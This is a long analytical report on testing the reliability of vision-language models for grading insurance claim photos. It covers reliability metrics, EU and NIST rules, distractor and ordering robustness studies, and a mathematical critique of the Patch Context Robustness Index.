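Two of the predictability metrics, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. Discrimination is the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A model that reports 90% confidence for every photo and is right on 90% of them has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which photos to check. Its Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is still 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score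 for predictability in their overall score, so an insurer that plans to send doubtful photos to staff should look at discrimination separately.

The safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. If the system breaks a rule on 2% of tasks and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a hard limit, because a rare disaster can have little effect on an average.

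The researchers used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys earlier work had checked. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

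The small overall gain in reliability came mainly from τ-bench, with barely any improvement on GAIA. The results also differed a good deal by dimension:

- Outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.
- Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.
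- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is not reassuring for an insurer.

Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise, which may partly explain the flat overall trend. Each benchmark also used only one agent set-up, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The detailed findings on consistency and rewording are more useful to a buyer than the overall trend because they identify particular things to test.

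Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

They recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving a system from a pilot to full use, with higher levels for more autonomous systems. A model that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a claims handler who reviews every grade, but it would be unacceptable if it approved payments by itself.

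### What laws and standards require

Laws and standards give the insurer very little help in setting numerical targets. The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

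Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the supporting standards appear. The first group includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not seem to include motor claims, so the insurer can probably choose its model without meeting Article 15.

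Medical devices fall in the second group. High-risk systems that read scans will have to meet Article 15 from August 2028. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires makers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and it too leaves them to justify the figures.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European Commission's request to the European standards bodies covers robustness, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only the standard on quality management by October 2026. A separate European project on robustness began only on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body. Tamponi and colleagues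 doubt that general standards can be enough, because the right test depends so much on the use. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared, regularly updated collection of test methods.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is further along, and ISO lists it as a final draft awaiting formal approval. It would require a company to choose its own threshold before the test and justify it in writing. One of its methods measures the drop in performance under changed conditions. Another measures the share of individual test cases that fail, for example because the output changed when it should have stayed the same. The second method suits the van test. It also takes less work, because a tester can compare two outputs without knowing the right answer.

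In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. NIST is revising the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version for critical infrastructure.

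### How companies check their systems now

Surveys suggest that many companies deploy AI systems with weak evidence of their reliability. In June 2026 VentureBeat surveyed 157 companies with at least 100 employees. Its *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that half had released an AI feature or agent that passed their internal tests and then failed in front of customers, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only about a quarter checked the quality of live output in real time, and 17% had no dedicated testing tool. The companies chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. Still, such failures are to be expected when test inputs are cleaner than real ones.

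*Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 74% of the agents studied depended mainly on human evaluation, and that practitioners named reliability as their greatest difficulty. Human review works well for a few hundred cases, but at two minutes per letter, one pass through a test of 3,000 letters would take 100 hours.

Managers seem aware of the problem. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by the software company Workato and Harvard Business Review, in which only 6% fully trusted AI agents to handle essential business processes from start to finish. Even so, 86% said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. The survey covers AI agents in general and doesn't measure how often companies test whether irrelevant context affects models that read images.

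### The insurer's requirements

The table below lists what the insurer might require of Model A and Model B. The first five limits follow from the costs, and the insurer sets the other three by judgement.

| What can go wrong | Cost of one case | Limit | Smallest test that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a damaged panel as undamaged | £200 | 1% | 300 damaged panels, no misses |
| Grades damage too low | £100 | 2% | 150 claims, no such error |
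| Grades lesser damage as "replace" | £400 | 0.5% | 600 claims with lesser damage, no such error |
| Gives a wrong accident date that the form check misses | £1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 letters, no such error |
| Writes a misleading file note | £10 | 5% | 60 notes, none misleading |
| Changes the grade when irrelevant context appears | Varies | 1% | 300 pairs, no changes |
| Changes the grade when nothing has changed | Varies | 1% | 300 claims run twice, no changes |
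| Grades a missing or unusable photo instead of passing it on | Varies | 1% | 300 such photos, all passed on |

If each of the first five errors occurred as often as its limit allows, together they would cost the insurer £7.50 per claim. If the model saves less than that in staff time, the limits are too loose or the project isn't worth doing. If neither model can meet a limit, the insurer can narrow the task, for example by having a person confirm every "replace".

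The test sizes are minimums for a model that makes no mistakes, and paired tests also have sampling error. The limits also have to hold after launch, when the supplier may update the model and customers may start sending different photos. The insurer can test most of the table on past claims, but to test the effect of irrelevant context it needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the added material, and its archive is unlikely to contain many.

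## Building tests with irrelevant context

The insurer has to make most of its test pairs itself, by copying real claims and adding something irrelevant to each copy. A different answer for the copy counts as a flip. Most of the work is making sure that only the added material could have caused it.

### From a real claim to a test pair

The test can reuse the 500 claims that staff drew at random to see which inputs arrive. The sample needs plenty of claims in each grade, so that a model that always answers "dent" scores badly. It also needs difficult photos. Clutter probably does the most harm when the answer is already uncertain, so a test made only of large, sunlit dents would miss much of the problem.

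Staff then decide the correct answers before anyone runs a model. Two assessors grade each panel from the photo alone, and a third settles disagreements. The final repair invoice is an unreliable source for these answers because the garage may have found damage that the photo doesn't show.

The next step is to make changed copies, each with only one alteration. If a copy adds both a van to the photo and a paragraph to the letter, either could have caused the model's answer to flip.

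Reviewers who have not seen the answer key should then confirm that the correct answer is still the same, working from a mix of clean and changed copies. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) added whole documents to questions about long reports, and its reviewers flagged 42 of 274 questions for repair. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) added objects to photographs and had to regenerate only 367 of 48,600 images. The difference makes sense because a second report on the same topic can easily contain the answer, while adding a birdcage next to a dog doesn't change what the animal is.

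Both copies need the same model version, prompt, image size, output limit and scoring program. Bae and colleagues used clean photos of 224 by 224 pixels and cluttered ones of 1,024 by 1,024, so comparing the two mixes the effect of clutter with that of image size. Their comparisons between one added object and four are fair because all of those images are the same size.

The insurer also has to run each copy several times. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, a study from the software company ServiceNow, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) ran every question five times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and had a second model mark each answer three times. Average accuracy varied by less than one point between runs, but single answers can still vary. Repeating the unchanged copy shows how often they do and gives the noise floor, the value a score takes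 from random variation alone. Alternating clean and changed copies also helps, because an unannounced update by the supplier then affects both.

Finally, the insurer keeps the test pairs from the suppliers whose models it is testing. A supplier that has the pairs can train on them or adjust its prompts until its model passes. The insurer can give each supplier 30 practice pairs made from other claims, which is enough to sort out the format. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, testing sends the supplier the inputs, so the contract should forbid training on them and the insurer should keep the answer key.

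### Clutter in the image

Photographing the same car twice, once with a wrecked van behind it and once without, gives the most realistic pair. Staff could make 30 such pairs in a yard with a tripod, but not 300, and even a passing cloud changes the light between shots. Editing images takes much less work and leaves the light alone. But when Bae and colleagues pasted objects into photos, the models' responses tended to mention that the picture might be a composite, so the researchers used an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to blend the objects in.

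An image generator can also alter the dent. The insurer can guard against this by copying the original pixels of the car back over the edited picture. It should also run the clean photo through the same editor, asking it to change something trivial, such as a patch of hedge. If that edit also changes the grade, the cause is the editing rather than the van.

Bae and colleagues started from 4,050 photos, each with one main object from one of nine classes, and added one to four other objects to each photo. Some of the added objects fitted the correct answer, such as a birdcage near a bird. Others suggested a different answer, such as a birdcage near a vehicle, or were unrelated to any of the classes, such as a television. They tested four downloadable reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose. It fell most when the objects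 suggested a wrong answer, and little or not at all when they fitted the correct one.

A lookalike must lead to a wrong answer if the model grades it by mistake. If the car behind the hatchback also has a dent, a model that grades the wrong car will still answer "dent" and pass the test. If a wrecked van is there instead, a model that grades the van will answer "replace", which reveals the mistake.

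### Unrelated text and extra images

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares the effects of distracting text and distracting images. The researchers built 8,100 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the distracting text and an image generator to make the distracting pictures, which showed landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects. The paper reports scores with and without distractors for 15 models, including three built for reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three individual models and the average across all 15.

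| Change to the question | Average of 15 | GPT-4o | VL-Rethinker (reasoning) | o4-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image added where there was none | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Unrelated image added next to the real one | −0.3 | −2.1 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Unrelated text added where there was no hint | −5.1 | −2.0 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Unrelated text added to a useful hint | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

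Irrelevant text did more harm than irrelevant images, and reasoning models were also affected. Three models scored more than 6 points higher when an irrelevant picture was added to the real one. A useless picture shouldn't help that much, so the two halves of the test may have differed in some other way. Results for some models, including the InternVL2 family, also need caution because those models had trained on ScienceQA. This is a good reason to use a test that suppliers have never seen.

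How much added text lowers accuracy seems to depend on the kind of text. Contradictory hints lowered VL-Rethinker's accuracy by 3.0 points, misleading hints by 2.9, and irrelevant hints by 1.3, while complete non sequiturs did not lower it. These figures can't all come from the same runs as the table, where added hints lowered the model's accuracy by 5.8 points overall, so only the order of the hint types is informative.

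Added text was no longer more harmful than an unrelated image when Liu and colleagues repeated the test on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes. Qwen2-VL, a small downloadable model, lost 5.1 points with added text and 10.2 with an unrelated image, and GPT-4o lost about 3 with either. Claim photos resemble everyday scenes more than school diagrams, so the ScienceQA results don't justify skipping the insurer's image tests.

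*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful set of categories for wording the added text. It studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards extra material, even when that material is irrelevant or false. In 800 of its 1,500 handmade items, the photo and question stay fixed while the accompanying text varies across eight conditions, with three statements in each. In the other 700, the question needs no image ("A large gray animal with a trunk and tusks is an…"), and the picture shows the answer, a partial match such as a rhinoceros, or something unrelated such as a truck.

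The table applies four of the eight text conditions to the insurer. The example in the second column is a photo of a doormat that reads "welcome", with the question "What does the mat say?"

| Added text | Doormat example | Claims example | Irrelevant to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of the photo | The mat is in front of the doorway | The car is silver | Yes |
| False of the photo but possible | The mat reads "DEPARTURE" | The rear door only has a scratch | No, it is conflicting evidence |
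| True of something related | Doormats remove dirt from shoes | Vans often need new doors | Yes |
| True of something unrelated | The largest planet is Jupiter | My daughter starts school in May | Yes |

Two of the others use impossible statements, such as "Dogs cannot bark", and two use single words. The single words always name a wrong answer, so a model that shifts towards one can't become correct by luck.

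The second row is the most likely to confuse a tester. A customer who writes that the door only has a scratch is giving evidence about the damage, so the insurer needs a rule for cases where the letter and the photo disagree, and should test that rule separately. Goyal and colleagues deliberately report no results for any model, so their set can guide testers in writing distractors but doesn't show that distractors mislead models.

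Neutral distractors, such as the school sentence, test whether extra material affects the model's answer at all, while misleading ones, such as the old repair, test whether the model confuses the target with something similar. That confusion is probably the greater risk in claims. The insurer needs both types, because a model that passes with the school sentence may still fail with the old repair. Later sections cover two more artificial methods, cutting the image into patches and adding invented words.

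### Extra pages in long documents

With documents, the insurer can often start with a complete file and remove the irrelevant pages. Staff mark the pages that contain the answer, and the insurer compares the model's answers on those pages alone with its answers on the whole file. The irrelevant pages are then completely natural because they were already in the file.

Pottanigari and colleagues tested four commercial models this way, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using 5,163 questions about 1,445 internal support documents of up to 50 pages. When the models received page images, including the whole document lowered average accuracy from 70.8% to 69.8%. When they received extracted text, it raised average accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. These results are limited evidence of robustness because half of the documents had four pages or fewer and so contained little to distract the models.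 The figures are also averages, in which gains and losses can cancel out.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) counted the gains and losses from added pages separately. It used 847 questions about long PDFs, with each page supplied as both an image and text. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small downloadable model, scored 54.7% when given only the pages that annotators had marked as evidence. Accuracy fell to 48.4% when the researchers added the three other pages that a search program ranked as most relevant, a drop of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.8). With the added pages, 13.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right, so the outcome changed on about a fifth of the questions.

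Adding the three least relevant pages lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 49.4%, but changed fewer outcomes (9.5% went from right to wrong and 4.2% from wrong to right). Lookalike pages therefore seem to make answers less stable, even where they hardly change average accuracy. The model that marked the answers agreed with a person on 98.3% of a sample of 120.

These results leave open whether the harm comes from what the extra pages contain or simply from their number. Luo and colleagues designed *MUDDLE* to separate the two. Each of its 270 questions appears with its source document alone, with two or four documents on a similar topic, and with two or four random documents of similar length. The source keeps a fixed position for every model. GPT-5 mini scored as follows:

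| Documents added | Similar topic | Random topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Two | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Four | 70.7% | 74.8% |

Random documents did little harm, while similar ones lowered scores by 3 to 4 points more. The effect was weaker or less regular in the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and the researchers ran each condition only once. With Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the least relevant pages did almost as much harm as the most relevant. One likely reason is that those pages came from the same document as the question, so even the least relevant shared its subject and vocabulary.

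*MUDDLE* reports distractor results only for extracted text, because one provider accepted at most 50 images per request and a source with its added documents often exceeded 50 pages. The insurer may face similar limits with large files. If the software silently drops the pages over the limit, the test measures the effect of missing evidence instead of distraction.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of 15,000 questions on real PDFs, tests models with the question alone, as well as with the evidence pages, three pages found by search, or the full document. The question-alone condition is useful because a question that a model can answer without a document is a poor test of whether extra pages confuse it.

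### The order of the material

Customers upload photos and letters in any order, and the grade shouldn't depend on it. An order test only rearranges the input, so both copies have the same length and content. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models this way on 12 datasets, with more than 400,000 trials in May 2026. They presented each item in up to six orders and counted it as changed if its answers weren't all the same. The table gives the percentage of items that changed for three leading models of the time and the average for all 18.

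| What the researchers reordered | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Average of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11 | 13 | 9 | 36 |
| Text passages | 13 | 24 | 23 | 41 |
| Ranked documents | 8 | 11 | 26 | 26 |
| Images | 10 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Mixed text and images | 25 | 26 | 24 | 50 |

Every model was affected. More capable models changed their answers less often, but even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 13.4% of items on average. Most models did worst on mixed text and images, the row closest to a claim file. The scores in that row are also less certain, because another model had to judge the free-form answers.

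These percentages are higher than a simple paired test would give. A model that departs from its usual answer on 3% of runs will do so at least once in six runs 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶), even if order has no effect. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also ran some items six times in the same order. On a set of medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of items with the order fixed and 10% with it shuffled. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order was run-to-run variation. They ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the other models' run-to-run variation is unknown.

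### Three common faults

The most serious fault is a distractor that changes the right answer. Reordering images does this whenever a question mentions "the second photo", and Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 items in one dataset for this reason. In documents, the usual cause is a second copy of the fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) hid the official evidence page for questions whose answer also appeared elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 93.8% of the 32 questions tested, compared with 33.3% of control questions. A page outside the marked evidence may therefore also contain the answer. Old versions can cause the same fault. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test on workplace records, includes earlier versions of documents that may themselves be valid answers. A superseded repair estimate, for example, is a fair distractor only if the question makes clear which estimate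 is wanted.

Testers can also mistake the effect of added length for the effect of distraction. Even in *MUDDLE*, where the page counts match closely, the two similar documents made the input about 11% longer in characters than the two random ones. The same problem can occur with images. Suppose a tester widens a photo from 1,600 by 1,280 pixels to 2,400 by 1,280 to make room for a van. At 32 pixels per block, the photo grows from 2,000 blocks to 3,000. A service with a limit of 2,500 blocks would have to shrink the photo, including the dent, by about 9% in each direction. The model might then miss the dent because it is smaller, regardless of what was added beside it. Testers can measure how much of the effect comes from size by using a control copy with the same added area or length but neutral content.

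The third fault is making the test so artificial that its results don't predict performance on real claims. Abstract art next to a science question has no obvious counterpart in the claims an insurer receives, and the reversal between ScienceQA and RealWorldQA shows how poorly results can carry over. To check its own test, the insurer can take 100 past claims with naturally cluttered photos, have assessors grade them, and see whether the model that flips more often on the edited pairs also makes more mistakes on these claims. If it doesn't, the insurer should give the edited pairs little weight. A sample of 100 can reveal only large differences, but that is enough to identify a test with no predictive value.

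### Three paired items for the insurer

The items below all come from the claim for the silver hatchback. Each has a clean copy, a copy with a misleading distractor, and a control copy with neutral material of the same size.

| | Clutter in the photo | Unrelated text | Extra pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the grade of the rear left door? | What is the grade of the rear left door? | On what date did the accident happen? |
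| Correct answer | Dent | Dent | 14 March 2026 |
| Clean copy | The car in front of a hedge | The photo and a short letter about the accident | The letter alone |
| Misleading copy | A wrecked van in front of the hedge | The letter also says: "Two years ago a garage replaced the front left door after another accident." | Three pages about the earlier claim, with its accident date of 9 May 2024 |
| Control copy | The same van, undamaged | The letter also says: "We bought the car from my brother and have always liked the colour." | Three pages of policy terms without dates |
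| What people confirm | The van doesn't cover or shade the door | The sentence can't refer to the rear door or this accident | No added page mentions the accident of 2026 |

Each item's distractor points to a particular wrong answer ("replace" in the first two, 9 May 2024 in the third). If the model gives that answer only when it gets the misleading copy, the distractor is the likely cause. A change to some other wrong answer is weaker evidence, and the repeated runs help show whether it is noise.

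Small mistakes in the added text would invalidate the items. If the added sentence said only that "a garage replaced the door", a careful reader might wonder whether it meant the rear door. If the old correspondence included a note about the new accident, it would become relevant. The third item can also test whether page order matters, with the old pages placed before the letter in one copy and after it in another.

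With 300 claims, three copies of each and five runs per copy, testing one type of item takes 4,500 calls to a model. Testing all three types on both Model A and Model B takes 27,000. A trial with 20 claims is worth running first, because a badly worded distractor is much easier to fix before staff have copied it into 300 letters.

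## Scoring sensitivity to the rest of the image: the Patch Context Robustness Index

The insurer's test pairs add clutter to clean photos, which means editing hundreds of images and checking each one. The Patch Context Robustness Index (PCRI) removes context instead. A tester cuts each image into patches, asks the benchmark question about every patch, and compares the results with those for whole images. If the model does better on a patch than on the whole image, Patel and colleagues infer that the rest of the image distracted it. The method needs no editing and works on any benchmark with an answer key. However, a model that clutter doesn't affect at all can still get a strongly negative score, which is a serious flaw.

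### How to compute the index

The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask the question about each whole image and compute the model's score on the benchmark, P_whole.
2. Divide each image into a grid of n × n equal patches that don't overlap, and ask the same question about each patch separately. A 2 × 2 grid gives four patches and a 3 × 3 grid gives nine.
3. For each image, use the answer key to find the patch on which the model scored best, and keep only that result.
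4. Compute the benchmark score from these best results, P_patch.

PCRI = 1 − P_patch / P_whole

Suppose the insurer asks a model to grade the damage in five photos, using a 2 × 2 grid.

| Photo | Whole photo | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
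| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

The model is right on three of the five whole photos, so P_whole is 0.6. Four of the five photos have at least one patch that it gets right, so P_patch is 0.8. PCRI is 1 − 0.8 / 0.6 = −0.33.

Patel and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the rest of the image distracts the model, as it may have done in photos 2 and 5. A positive score means that the task needs more of the image than one patch shows. In photo 3, for example, the grid may have cut the door in two. They take a score near zero as a sign of robustness. Their own examples come from RealWorldQA, the set of questions about everyday scenes. A model found a stop sign in single patches but missed it in the full picture, and it could count the pedestrians only when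 given the whole scene.

The ratio becomes unstable when P_whole is small, so the paper sets a minimum:

P_whole ≥ chance level + the larger of 0.01 and 2 × standard error

The standard error measures how much P_whole would vary with a different sample of questions. To estimate it, the tester redraws the questions at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and computes the score each time. The five photos fail this check. With four options, chance is 0.25 and two standard errors come to about 0.44, so P_whole would have to be at least 0.69. With 100 photos, the minimum falls to about 0.35, so a score of 0.6 passes. According to the paper, every combination of model and benchmark in the study passed. The check applies only to P_whole, and the formula does not adjust P_patch for lucky guesses.

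Each image needs one query for the whole image and n² for its patches, so 300 photos take 1,500 calls on a 2 × 2 grid and 3,000 on a 3 × 3 grid. The cost may rise less steeply than the number of calls if the service counts tokens by image size. On Anthropic's service, for example, a photo of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels takes 3,888 tokens and each of its quarters takes 972, so the four quarters together cost about as much as the whole. A service that uses a fixed number of tokens per image charges as much for each patch as for the whole image.

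### The study of 19 models

Patel and colleagues computed PCRI for 19 models on 15 benchmarks, using 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids. All the models have downloadable weights and date from 2024 or early 2025. They range from about one billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Their names usually include the parameter count. For example, InternVL2.5-26B has 26 billion. The table gives the results as the paper's text describes them.

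| Task type | Benchmarks | Reported PCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | MS-COCO Captions | Most negative, down to −0.49 on a 2 × 2 grid and −0.75 on a 3 × 3 grid |
| Multiple choice | AI2D, BLINK, MMMU, MMStar, RealWorldQA, ScienceQA | Moderately negative |
| Yes/no | AMBER, HallusionBench, MME, POPE | Mildly negative for most models, but −0.30 for Pixtral-12B on a 3 × 3 grid |
| Open question | ChartQA, GQA, TextVQA, VizWiz | Slightly positive, mostly 0.003 to 0.19 |

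Most models had a negative average score, and the finer grid generally made scores more negative, except on the open questions. The paper names InternVL2-26B and Qwen2-VL-72B as the most robust. On multiple-choice questions, InternVL2.5-26B averaged −0.036 on the coarser grid and −0.079 on the finer one, and Qwen2-VL-72B averaged −0.013 and −0.027. The text switches between the names InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, which are different releases, but the result tables list only InternVL2.5.

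Patel and colleagues suggest three causes for the negative scores. Models may fail to filter out the background, they may link the words of the question to the wrong parts of the image, or the extra tokens of a full image may spread their attention too thinly. They also attribute the larger models' robustness to design features, such as how those models handle different image sizes. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. A test would have to vary one feature of a model at a time.

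No later study seems to have applied PCRI to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The most closely related work is *RCI* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same Oracle team, presented at the same conference. *RCI* uses the same formula under the name Region Comprehension Index, but treats the result as a property of the benchmark. A negative score then means that a single region is enough to answer the questions, and scores of −0.30 or lower count as "strong local".

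The two readings conflict. If BLINK gets −0.5 because its questions are about small details, the score isn't evidence that a model is easily distracted. Agarwal and colleagues report that benchmark scores from three models correlate at 0.91 or higher, so a benchmark with a low score for one model tends to have a low score for the others. Much of the variation in PCRI therefore comes from the choice of questions. A buyer can still compare two models on the same questions, but a single score means little unless the buyer knows which benchmark it came from.

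### Negative scores without any distraction

The tester uses the answer key to choose the best patch, so a model gets four or nine chances at each question, against one chance with the whole image. Patel and colleagues don't work out how much this matters, but the arithmetic is simple. On a four-option question, the chance that at least one of several independent guesses is right is:

- over 4 patches: 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%
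- over 9 patches: 1 − 0.75⁹ = 92%

A model that scores 60% on whole images and only guesses on patches gets a PCRI of 1 − 0.68 / 0.60 = −0.14 on a 2 × 2 grid and 1 − 0.92 / 0.60 = −0.54 on a 3 × 3 grid. This model can't use the patches at all, but under the paper's interpretation, its negative scores mean that the rest of the image distracts it badly.

A more realistic case is a model that clutter doesn't affect. Suppose one patch contains the whole door, and the model grades it correctly 60% of the time, exactly as often as with the whole photo. On the other patches it guesses independently. The best patch is then wrong only if the model fails on the door and every guess fails too:

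P_patch = 1 − 0.4 × 0.75³ = 0.83 on a 2 × 2 grid

P_patch = 1 − 0.4 × 0.75⁸ = 0.96 on a 3 × 3 grid

This gives PCRI scores of −0.39 and −0.60. Removing the rest of the photo did not change how well the model graded the door, so a fair measure of distraction would be zero.

These figures assume independent guesses, but real guesses are probably less varied. For example, a model may answer "none" for every patch without the door. If it made the same guess on all those patches, it would get only one extra chance per question, and PCRI would be 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.75) / 0.60 = −0.17 on either grid.

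The paper's own results on finer grids show that answers on patches are not independent guesses. With 25 patches, independent guesses on a four-option question would include a right one 99.9% of the time. Patel and colleagues gave Molmo-1B, a small model, a 5 × 5 grid and found the opposite of what guessing would produce:

| Grid | ChartQA | AMBER | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | +0.24 | −0.04 | −0.52 |
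| 4 × 4 | +0.30 | −0.03 | −0.56 |
| 5 × 5 | +1.00 | +0.55 | +0.38 |

A score of exactly 1 means that the model got nothing right on ChartQA from any of the 25 patches. On AMBER, a yes/no benchmark, 0.55 means that the model scored less than half as much on its best patches as on whole images. Even a model that always answered "no" should do better than that if the answers are balanced. The paper attributes these results to patches that contain too little of the image. That explains the ChartQA score, but on AMBER it seems more likely that the model stopped giving usable answers or that something went wrong in the run. Either way, the paper's advice to stay with 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 grids is sensible.

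For a yes/no question such as "Is this panel damaged?", the selection uses the answer key to pick a correct answer from inconsistent ones. If the panel is undamaged, the model fails only if it answers "yes" for all four patches. If the panel is damaged, a single "yes" is enough to pass, even if that patch shows a different panel with a dent.

Captioning has a similar problem, because caption scores vary from one attempt to the next and keeping the best of several raises the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four independent attempts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine is 1.49 above it. Suppose patches get the same average score as whole images, with a standard deviation of half that average. Selection alone would then produce a PCRI of −0.51 on a 2 × 2 grid and −0.74 on a 3 × 3 grid, close to the most extreme captioning scores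 in the study, −0.49 and −0.75. The paper doesn't report how much caption scores vary, so the match may be a coincidence, but selection could produce scores of that size.

Patel and colleagues have a good reason for taking the maximum, which is that most patches don't show what the question asks about. An average would mix one useful view with several useless ones. In the example of the door, the average success over four patches would be (0.60 + 3 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.34, giving a PCRI of +0.44 for a model whose true sensitivity to clutter is zero. Averaging would therefore replace one bias with another. The maximum is a reasonable way to test whether a model can answer from any single part of the image, but it has to be compared with a baseline that gives the model the same number of chances.

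Positive scores are more trustworthy than negative ones for the same reason. If a model does worse on the best of nine patches than on the whole image, even when that patch is picked using the answer key, the question probably needs more than one patch. The positive scores for ChartQA fit this explanation, since reading a chart usually means combining a bar with an axis and a legend.

### Why accurate models look robust

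Scores such as accuracy can't be higher than 1. P_patch therefore can't exceed 1 either, which sets a lower limit on PCRI:

lowest possible PCRI = 1 − 1 / P_whole

A model with 60% accuracy can score as low as −0.67, but a model with 98% accuracy can't score below −0.02. The table gives this lower limit for several accuracy levels, along with the PCRI of a model unaffected by clutter, calculated as in the door example.

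| Accuracy on whole images | No distraction, 2 × 2 | No distraction, 3 × 3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.39 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| 75% | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| 90% | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 92% | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 98% | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

None of these models is distracted, yet their scores on the finer grid range from −0.60 to −0.02. If the insurer computed PCRI for Model A (92%) and Model B (90%), Model A would probably look slightly more robust only because it is more accurate, and the score would add nothing to the accuracy figures the purchasing team already had.

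This also weakens the finding that larger models are more robust. InternVL2.5-26B and Qwen2-VL-72B are the largest models of their families in the study, and larger models tend to be more accurate, so we would expect these two to have PCRI scores near zero even if size had no effect on distraction. Readers can't check this directly, because the paper reports the PCRI scores without the whole-image scores used to calculate them.

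Accuracy figures from another paper allow a rough check. *PatchCue* (2026), which is about training models with patch-based visual cues, reports the whole-image accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This model is a newer and slightly larger relative of Qwen2-VL-2B, for which Agarwal and colleagues report scores on the same benchmarks. The table compares their scores for a 3 × 3 grid with the scores that the accuracy figures would produce with no distraction, assuming four options and independent guesses.

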